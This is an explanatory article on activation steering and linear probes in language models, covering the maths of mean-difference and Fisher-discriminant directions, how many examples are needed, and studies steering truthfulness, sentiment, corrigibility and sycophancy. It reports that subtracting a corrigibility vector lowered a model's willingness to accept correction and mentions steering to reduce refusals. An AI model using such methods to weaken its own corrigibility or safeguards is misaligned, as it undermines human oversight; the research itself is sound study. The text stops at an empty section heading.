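# Steering language models with probes and few examples: truthfulness, refusal and personalisation

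## What are probes and steering vectors?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in many steps, and then predicts the next word. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the intermediate numbers as input and estimates something from them, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the intermediate ones while the model runs to change the text it produces, for example to make it more truthful, reduce refusals, or bring it closer to one reader's taste. Neither technique retrains the model. Both can also be low-shot, meaning they need between one and a few hundred labelled examples.

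### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and applies the same operations to each. To process "bank" in a sentence that has already mentioned mud and fish, the model first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever "bank" occurs. That list starts the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

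Every layer adds to the total twice. The attention heads go first, and their job is to move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" from the stream for "bank", compares it with a "key" for each token up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then copies over a mix of information from those tokens, in proportion to the weights. In this way mud and fish leave a trace in the stream for "bank" and tip it toward the riverside meaning, an example that comes from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). After the heads, a feed-forward block works on the stream of that one token, combining what the heads brought in and adding associations that the model learned in training. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as sums, which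 in simplified form are:

stream after attention = old stream + output of the attention heads

new stream = stream after attention + output of the feed-forward block

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the text and starts again.

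Here, an activation is the vector (list of numbers) that the model computes for one token at one layer, usually the residual stream at that point. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector added at layer 13 reaches every later layer and, through the attention heads, later tokens. Later components may partly cancel it, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what earlier layers had written.

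The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector has a sensible effect. It holds that models encode many concepts as directions, and that the distance of an activation along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. A good deal of experimental evidence supports the hypothesis, though nobody has shown that every concept works this way. A model also appears to store more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that, as a result, activating one concept slightly activates others.

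### Reading an activation

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. With h for the activation and w for the weights,

score = w·h

Suppose a toy model has a stream of only two numbers. Two true statements produce the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two false ones produce (2, 1) and (2, 3). A probe with weights (1, 4) gives the first true statement a score of 1×5 + 4×2 = 13 and the second a score of 19. The false statements score 6 and 14. The probe mostly separates true from false, but the second false statement scores higher than the first true one.

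The standard measure of such a probe is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The probe scores the true statement higher in three of the four true-false pairs here, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to separate the classes better. With weights (1, 1), both true statements score 7 and the false ones score 3 and 5, so AUROC rises to 1. The trained weight vector is the probe direction.

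AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no cutoff between "true" and "false". But it can make a probe look more reliable than it is, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may still raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare.

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The paper compares its probes, which measure an image classifier without influencing it, to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In one classifier, ResNet-50, a probe at the first block misclassified 94% of test images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31% at the last block. The pixels already contained the information needed to name the object, but the layers brought it into a form that a weighted sum could use, which is the only form a linear probe can detect.

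### Changing an activation

Steering also starts from examples, commonly contrastive pairs. The two texts in a pair are alike except that only the first shows the target behaviour. A developer runs the model on both texts, records the activations, and subtracts the second text's activations from the first's. Averaging the results over all pairs gives the mean difference. In the toy model, if (5, 2) is paired with (2, 1) and (3, 4) with (2, 3), the differences are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the mean difference is (2, 1). This direction differs slightly from the probe direction, (1, 1), although both came from the same four examples.

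The simplest way to use such a vector is additive steering. With v for the steering vector and a for the steering strength,

h' = h + a·v

Adding the steering vector (2, 1) at strength 2 changes an activation of (3, 4) to (7, 6). At strength −1, the activation becomes (1, 3), which should push behaviour in the opposite direction. At a given strength, every activation gets the same shift, whatever the text is about.

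Directional ablation instead removes whatever an activation has along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v / v·v) v

For (3, 4), h·v is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and v·v is 5, so ablation subtracts 2v and leaves (−1, 2). For (1, 3), it subtracts only v and also leaves (−1, 2). The amount subtracted now depends on the input, and an activation with no component along v doesn't change. Geometrically, this is a projection that sets the component along v to zero and keeps the rest of the activation. Ablation has no strength to tune, but it can only remove a concept.

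### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Before 2023, researchers who steered text generators generally found each vector by numerical optimisation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another could be enough. In their method, activation addition, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, adding a wedding vector at the best layer led to more than 90% of completions mentioning weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Love and weddings are easy targets, though, because a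 few related words are enough for a completion to count as a success.

Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. They took differences between activations from contrasting inputs, typically using 5 to 128 examples, and extracted the main axis along which those differences vary. They applied the result to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and several other concepts. Their methods of control include both operations above, addition and projection. They also tried computing a new vector for each input by running that input under two opposed prompts. This steered markedly better than a fixed vector but required extra computation for every input.

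In December 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier surname) introduced contrastive activation addition. The method uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which reduces the effect of quirks in any single prompt. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the "yes" letter counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The method takes the difference between the activations at the two answer letters, averages it over all the pairs to get the steering vector, and adds that vector at every token after the user's prompt.

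In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering barely changed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that the method consistently steered all seven behaviours tested. The effect was clearer in open-ended answers. When told that people should eat only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed when the sycophancy vector was applied with one sign and recommended a balanced diet when it was applied with the other.

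### The choices behind every vector

A model has many possible truthfulness vectors, because someone has to choose the examples, the layer, the token position at which to read activations, the method that turns activations into a direction, and the strength.

The meaning of a direction depends on the examples used to compute it. In the multiple-choice format, Panickssery and colleagues could distinguish activations for "A" from activations for "B", whatever the question. If the desired answer were always "A", the vector would partly encode the letter. That part cancels only if the desired answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others.

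Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They ran this search on the same 50 questions they used to report the effects, so the reported effects are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

Token position may matter as much as anything else. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the intervention fixed in three open models and varied only the text and tokens that supplied the activations. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average when they read the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, compared with 20% when they averaged over an answer that displayed it. Each figure is the best over a range of layers and strengths, so poor tuning is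 unlikely to explain the difference. Their explanation is that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour.

A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily change the model's behaviour when used for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether a small arithmetic model would answer correctly, but they found no direction that consistently improved its reasoning.

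If the strength a is too small, steering has no effect, but Panickssery and colleagues limited theirs because larger multipliers degraded the text. The value of a means little without the length of v, since doubling either has the same effect. A strength of 2 in one paper may therefore add a vector of the same size as a strength of 10 in another.

### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to a model's computation while the model runs. Panickssery and colleagues had that access because Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2, the numbers that training produced. They loaded the model on their own hardware and modified it to save activations and add vectors. A company that keeps its weights private can do the same with its own models. Ordinary users of a chat service can't add vectors this way because they can only send text.

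In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. With the feature set to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Anthropic chose the feature and the setting for that demonstration, but Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone experiment with steering directly.

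Users can change the tokens that enter the model by prompting it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples. Steering changes the activations and leaves the prompt and weights alone, so the model behaves as it did originally once the developer stops adding the vector. Steering is still closely related to fine-tuning, because adding the same vector to every token at one layer is equivalent to changing a constant term in that layer. Turner and colleagues therefore call their vectors "virtual bias terms". The two methods differ in how they find the numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts weights over many small steps to reduce an error, while computing a mean difference only requires running the model over the examples and subtracting one mean from the other.

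The approaches can also be combined. A system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before the conversation) raised the corrigibility score of the larger Llama 2 model from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it further to 0.93.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Researchers who steer toward "truth" may mean either truthfulness or honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. We can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, and honesty by comparing it with the system's beliefs. Here, a language model's "beliefs" are only what its activations represent as true, so an honest model does not assert what it represents as false.

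Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model that represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney" is honest but not truthful. If the same model answers "Canberra" because the user hinted at it, the answer is true but the model is not honest. A model that represents Canberra as the capital and still answers "Sydney" is neither honest nor truthful.

Zou and colleagues divide false answers into failures of capability, where the model never learned the fact, and failures of honesty, where the right answer is already somewhere in the activations. Steering could plausibly fix failures of honesty, but it is hard to see how adding one vector could supply a missing fact.

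Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because there was no settled account of what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also noted that a system that gains from saying false things could pass an honesty check by coming to believe them. But testing truthfulness requires someone who knows the right answer, and there may be no such person for the questions people most want to ask a machine. Using a probe would not require such a person when the question is asked, provided the probe detects the model's representation of truth and not something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

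## Which direction should be taken from the labelled examples?

In the toy model above, the same four examples produced a mean difference of (2, 1) and a probe direction of (1, 1), which point roughly the same way. In a real model, whose activations contain thousands of numbers, the two can be almost at right angles. A developer who wants to steer the model must then choose whether to add one of them or a direction in between.

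### The candidates

Most probes come from logistic regression. This method turns the score w·h into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The mean difference needs no fitting. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations with and without the concept,

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This formula ignores how widely the examples in each class scatter around their average. The Fisher discriminant, a classic tool of statistics, takes the scatter into account:

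w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which lists how much each number in the activation varies among examples of the same class (its variance) and how much each pair of numbers varies together (their covariance). Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight on numbers that vary a lot and raises it on numbers that vary little. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the one from this direction. Given unlimited examples from such classes, logistic regression finds the same direction.

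With few examples, the two methods can give different directions. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so Σ has more than eight million distinct entries. A hundred examples are too few to estimate these accurately, and the estimated Σ has no inverse. Logistic regression still returns a direction, but with so few examples, many directions usually separate the classes perfectly. Unless the developer penalises large weights, logistic regression tends toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which may not be the Fisher discriminant.

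The standard repair is to add the same amount, λ, to every variance before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This regularised family ranges from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. When λ is very large, the differences between the variances have little effect and w points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, the covariances matter more and w turns toward the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per number. They need this unit because scales differ widely between models, with τ about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

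### Why a probe leans away from the mean difference

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. On average, true statements are 2 higher on x and 1 higher on y, so Δμ is (2, 1) as before. Within each class, x has a variance of 1 and y a variance of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The Fisher discriminant is then each difference divided by the variance of that number, which gives (2/1, 1/0.1) = (2, 10). Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.20, 0.98) and Δμ is (0.89, 0.45). The classes differ twice as much on x, but the discriminant gives x less weight because its variance is ten times that of y.

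For bell-shaped classes, the AUROC of a direction w depends only on the gap between the class averages along w, which is w·Δμ, and the variance along w, which is w·Σw:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(2 × variance))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the discriminant (2, 10), both the gap and the variance are 14, and AUROC is 0.996. For Δμ, the gap is 5 and the variance 4.1, so AUROC is 0.960. The average variance τ is 0.55 here, and the family runs between the two as follows:

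| λ | Direction (length 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.996 |
| τ | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.983 |
| 10τ | (0.86, 0.50) | 0.964 |
| very large (mean difference) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.960 |

The discriminant is therefore the better probe. Whether it is also the better steering vector depends on how the later layers use x and y, which the table does not show. If the model's behaviour depends on x, Δμ is better, because a push of length 1 along it moves x by 0.89, about 4.6 times as far as the same push along the discriminant. If behaviour depends on y, the discriminant is better, because it moves y 2.2 times as far. Labelled examples show how x and y differ between true and false statements, but not which of them the model uses when it writes an answer. Finding that out requires steering the model and observing the effect.

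A probe may even give weight to a number whose average is the same in both classes. Suppose x contains a signal for truth plus some noise, and y contains only that same noise. The best score is x − y, because the subtraction cancels the noise. But steering with the weights (1, −1) lowers y as much as it raises x, whereas steering with the mean difference changes only x, because true and false statements have the same average y.

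*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch". Probe weights are a rule for measuring an activation, while a steering vector is a change in one. Changing units shows the difference. If we record x in units ten times smaller, every value of x becomes ten times larger, and so does the x part of the mean difference. But the probe's weight on x must become ten times smaller to give the same score. The effect of adding probe weights to activations therefore depends on the units, and there is no reason to expect the model's own units to be the right ones.

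Park and colleagues propose dual steering as an alternative to plain addition. Among all activations that reach a chosen probe score, it selects the one that changes the model's output probabilities least. In one demonstration on Gemma-3-4B, the goal was to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". Plain addition also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", though less so with a mean difference than with other directions. Dual steering moved probability directly between the verb forms. Park and colleagues worked only at the last step of the model, where the activation directly determines the output probabilities. Most steering happens many layers earlier, and their proof does not cover that case.

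### A theorem about the mean difference

There is also a mathematical argument for Δμ. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from contrastive pairs and look for a single vector v that carries the activation of each negative text as close as possible to that of its positive partner. They measure closeness by the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

where h₊ and h₋ are the two activations in a pair. The best v is the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋, because the mean of any set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them.

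The proof is sound, but it concerns distances between activations, and we want to change the text. Squared distance counts every number in the activation equally, including numbers that later layers hardly use. A vector could bring the activations very close to their targets and still miss the one component that matters for the text.

Im and Li's experiments are more direct evidence. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviours, using multiple-choice questions and the same layer for each method. Averaged over the seven, the probability of the target answer was 71% with the mean difference, 56% with the weights of a trained classifier, and 53% with the main axis along which the paired differences vary. Zou and colleagues used this last method to extract their directions. It would fail if all pairs differed by exactly the same vector, even though that would be ideal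 for steering, because there would be no variation from which to compute an axis.

Some of the gap may, however, come from differences in steering strength. Im and Li tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 for each method, but the vectors they multiplied had different lengths. The axis always had length 1, while the classifier vector's length equalled the spread of the activations along it. In their synthetic illustration, the classifier vector pointed in about the right direction but was much too short. A fair test of directions needs to apply each one with equal strength.

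### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison in November 2026. Earlier studies had mostly compared a trained probe with the mean difference, and some found that the mean difference steered better. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested directions across the regularised family, using 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ plus Δμ itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

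For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a list of true and false answers. They computed the directions from 2,944 answers to half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, split in half the same way. These samples are much larger than low-shot steering would use, so their estimates of Σ are better than a developer with a hundred examples could expect.

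To compare the directions fairly, they measured how much each one disturbed the model on 200 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to either concept. They used KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from the original. They then measured each direction's steering effect at the strength where its average divergence reached the same small value. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

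Probing worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 for both concepts in all three models. With the mean difference, Δμ, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best at much larger λ, where the direction is closer to Δμ. For example, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding it still made true answers more likely.

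The table gives the values of λ that Sadeghi and Becker could not distinguish from the best one. It also compares the direction at λ = τ with the mean difference, in their main experiment and in a control that I explain below.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering at λ = τ, relative to Δμ | The same with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
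| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference (Δμ), and no direction between the two clearly beat Δμ. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ (99–111% of its effect), and an intermediate direction beat both, with 27–56% more effect than Δμ on new reviews.

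Much of that difference between the concepts arose because the sentiment probe and the steering used different texts. In the main sentiment experiment, the probe scored up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which the probe scored the steering prompt itself. In this control, the direction at λ = τ steered sentiment only 22–54% as strongly as Δμ. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

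For truthfulness, the control removed an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma this reversed the ranking, and the direction at λ = τ steered 30% more strongly than Δμ, mainly because Δμ had lost two-thirds of its effect. Steering still worked best at a larger λ than probing did in all six cases.

Repeating the experiment at ten depths in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations, though the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ did not steer truthfulness at all. So the general finding that steering favours directions nearer the mean difference is much better supported than any particular value of λ.

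A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. The cosine between the probe directions and Δμ was only 0.25–0.46, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. The probe directions disturbed neutral text less, so pushes along them could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect, but this was not enough to make up for their poor alignment with Δμ. The calculation predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of the probe directions in Gemma, so something besides Δμ must matter there.

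The experiment measured the relative probability of the true answer, which can rise without changing the answer the model gives. Both the truthfulness directions and their test came from TruthfulQA, so a direction might have succeeded partly because of quirks of that dataset. The side effect was equal on Wikipedia sentences but may have differed on the questions themselves. Sadeghi and Becker computed every direction from the formula, so their results apply only indirectly to probes trained by logistic regression.

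### When an average of probes steers well

Trained probes did well in another setting, once the researchers combined several of them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what Llama-3.1-8B does when the system prompt and the user give opposite instructions, such as when one demands JSON (a structured data format) and the other plain prose. Across 41 such conflicts, the directions from different methods had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.02 between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the discriminant and logistic regression.

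They then tried to make the model follow the system prompt in four of these conflicts. Without steering, it did so in 13% of its coherent answers. The Fisher discriminant separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it raised that share only to 16% and caused refusals and repetition. Next they trained one logistic probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions, which raised the share to 53%. At a strength where the average reached 40%, the four individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may work better because it keeps what the four conflicts share and cancels details such as the difference between JSON and prose.

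The result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues shows that ranking directions by how well they separate the classes can put a nearly useless steering vector at the top. It doesn't show that probes can beat the mean difference, because they never steered with the mean difference. Δμ is a sensible starting point, since it needs no training and has the better record. But a developer who can do a few test runs should also try some intermediate values of λ on prompts not used to compute the directions.

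### Probes confined to directions that affect the output

Another approach is to find which directions the later layers respond to and train the probe only on those. Shafran and Geva did this with "causal probes" in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026). They first measured the "capacity" of directions, meaning how much the output probabilities change when an activation moves slightly along each one. They computed this from the model's derivatives, without the concept labels.

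In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive mainly to movement in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. An ordinary probe can also use the other directions, because information in them can help identify a concept even if no later layer uses it. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than ordinary probes, which may help explain why they tend to steer better.

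To build a causal probe, Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivities over many activations and kept the 128 directions with the greatest capacity. They then trained a linear probe, removing any part of its weights outside those directions after each training step. Across 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

In return, causal probes steered better than ordinary ones. Shafran and Geva gave each text a combined score for how strongly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median improvement was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. This supports their explanation of why ordinary probes steer poorly, since the only change was to remove directions with little effect on the output. However, causal probes often performed about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier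 to compute, so the practical gain is smaller than these percentages.

### Quadratic probes

All the directions so far are fixed, whereas a quadratic probe makes the push depend on the activation. Its score contains products of pairs of numbers as well as the numbers themselves:

score = h·Wh + w·h + b

W is a symmetric matrix of weights for the pairs. The direction in which this score rises fastest is 2Wh + w, which changes with h. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses that direction as the steering vector.

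If both classes follow bell curves, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the push becomes

Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − h) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − h)

The first term pulls the activation toward the average of the examples with the concept, and the second pushes it away from the average of those without. For example, if the activation h is a single number, true statements have an average of 4 and a variance of 1, and false statements have an average of 0 and a variance of 4, the push is (4 − h) + h/4 = 4 − 0.75h. A typical false statement, at h = 0, gets a push of 4, while a typical true one, at h = 4, gets a push of only 1. If both variances were 1, h would cancel and every activation would get a push of 4. When the two groups have equal covariances, the formula reduces to the Fisher discriminant. If the activation's components are also uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, it reduces to the mean difference.

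On TruthfulQA, Zhu and Khalili steered a single attention head of Llama-2-7B. An AI judge rated 41.6% of answers true with the quadratic probe, 39.5% with the mean difference and 38.1% with a linear probe. When they replaced the quadratic probe's push, which varies with the input, with its average over the training examples, the figure fell to 38.6%, so the gain came from adapting to each input. Adapting may also have a larger side effect, since the model predicted ordinary text somewhat worse with the quadratic probe than with the mean difference. Zhu and Khalili tuned each method for its best TruthfulQA score instead of comparing methods at the same level of side effect. In Gemma-3-12B the quadratic probe had a larger lead, 42.2% against 37.2%, and no such disadvantage.

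Steering that depends on the input normally requires extra computation for every token. This formula involves only a matrix multiplication and an addition, so a developer can often avoid the extra computation by merging the formula into the model's existing weights in advance. Merging works where a single matrix produces or receives the activation, as with the output of an attention head. It generally fails for the residual stream, where most of the methods above apply their vectors, because the stream also carries earlier values forward without passing them through any matrix.

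## How few examples are enough?

A developer who wants to steer a model toward a new behaviour may have only 20 labelled examples, far too few for the Fisher discriminant, which requires estimating covariances. The mean difference can work with less data because it requires only two averages, which become accurate with relatively few examples.

### The error in an estimated mean difference

Suppose each of the d numbers in an activation varies within a class with variance σ², independently of the other numbers and of the other examples. Averaging n examples from a class reduces the variance of each number to σ²/n. Subtracting one class average from the other adds their variances, giving 2σ²/n. The estimate is therefore the true Δμ plus an error vector whose expected squared length is 2σ²d/n.

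In thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost always nearly at right angles to Δμ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the estimate has a length of about √(‖Δμ‖² + 2σ²d/n), and its cosine with the true direction is

cos ≈ ‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + 2σ²d/n)

If ‖Δμ‖ = 10, σ² = 0.25 and d = 4,096, then with one example per class the squared length of the error is 2 × 0.25 × 4,096 = 2,048, compared with 100 for Δμ. The cosine between the estimated difference and Δμ is therefore 10/√2,148 = 0.22.

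| Examples per class | Cosine with Δμ | Length of the estimate | Length of the error, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 17.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.0 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 0.14 |

Even with ten examples, adding the estimate moves an activation by Δμ on average, but it also adds an error 1.4 times as long as Δμ. The harm this error does depends on the later layers. Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive mainly to about 1% of directions, so much of a random error may have little effect.

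Matched pairs reduce the error. If one text about tax returns is honest and another is dishonest, both activations contain the topic of tax, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. If shared content accounts for 0.20 of the total variance of 0.25, matching leaves a σ² of 0.05, and ten pairs reach a cosine of 0.84 instead of 0.57. The benefit comes entirely from collecting matched texts, because averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector as subtracting the two class averages.

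Estimates from real activations can also be more accurate than the formula suggests, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. If only 400 directions had a variance of 0.25 and the others hardly varied, the effective d would be 400, and ten examples per class would give a cosine of 0.91. This only helps if the total variance is smaller, because concentrating the same total in fewer directions would leave the expected squared error unchanged.

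More examples cannot remove an error that they all share. If the honest texts are also more formal than the dishonest ones, the vector will partly encode formality, however many texts the developer collects. If this bias has a length of 5 and is perpendicular to Δμ, the cosine can never exceed 10/√125 = 0.89. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used 128 examples per class throughout and changed only the dataset. The resulting vectors still differed widely in how often they changed the model's behaviour.

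### How quickly real vectors settle

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how a steering vector's direction changes with sample size in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. For each of 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 contrastive pairs, then compared it with vectors from 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

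These cosines slightly overstate the accuracy, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and share some of its error. In the worked example above, 100 examples have a true cosine of 0.91, and Braun's procedure would give 0.93. By the same calculation, a measured 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.87. Even after correcting for the overlap, a hundred or so pairs are usually enough to estimate the direction well.

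The number needed differs between datasets. Vectors settled with fewer pairs where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If a typical pair's difference has a cosine of 0.4 with the true direction, the formula gives a cosine of 0.90 after averaging about 22 pairs. If a typical pair's cosine is 0.2, reaching 0.90 takes about 100 pairs.

Braun also found that datasets whose vectors settled with fewer examples were generally easier to steer, as measured on 500 prompts not used to compute the vectors. A developer can therefore check a small dataset by splitting it in half and computing a vector from each part. If the two vectors point in very different directions, more examples will make the direction more stable, but the behaviour may still be hard to steer.

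### What additional examples buy

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. They conclude that about 10 examples are enough to capture the direction, while 100 or more allow stronger steering before the text loses coherence. They plot this result for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, which was most pronounced at a low steering strength when the dataset was small but kept getting stronger with steering strength when the dataset was larger.

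The error term may explain this, since doubling the strength also doubles the error. Vector length may also contribute. In the worked example, the estimate is 17.5 long with ten examples and 11.0 with a hundred, so the same multiplier adds a larger vector when there are fewer examples. Bas and Novak did observe that the raw difference between the classes shrank as they added examples.

Their examples were also not independent. The full set of 200 for each behaviour combined 20 questions with ten prompts, five that encouraged the behaviour and five that did not. An odd phrase in one prompt therefore appears in 20 examples. Adding more questions doesn't average it out, so these 200 examples provide less information than 200 written separately.

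*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors while training models to reason in a particular style. For one vector, Claude rewrote the model's own correct solutions in pairs, with one version for experts and one for beginners. Steered answers became more expert as the number of pairs grew, but levelled off at 100–150 pairs according to the graph's caption, or 20–50 according to the text. These figures include only pairs in which both rewrites remained correct and a judge scored their styles far apart. Zhang and colleagues used 200 pairs in their experiments.

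In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared how much data different methods need. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on a combination of how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance and its fluency. They measured sample efficiency by dividing the improvement from 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled texts per concept by the improvement from 144. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few texts. Several methods that train their intervention needed more, including A-PSR, which learns directions for all layers and adjusts the strength at every token.

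The mean difference kept a large share of its improvement with few texts, but that improvement was small. In a separate test with 24 texts per concept, it raised the score by 0.21 in Gemma-2-9B and by only 0.03 in the 2-billion-parameter version, while A-PSR raised it by 0.91 and 0.63. A-PSR was therefore already far ahead with 24 texts, even though it depended more on data. However, Yang and colleagues reused the strengths they had chosen with the full data. Vectors from fewer texts contain more error and might have worked better at a lower strength.

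### Simulating one step of training

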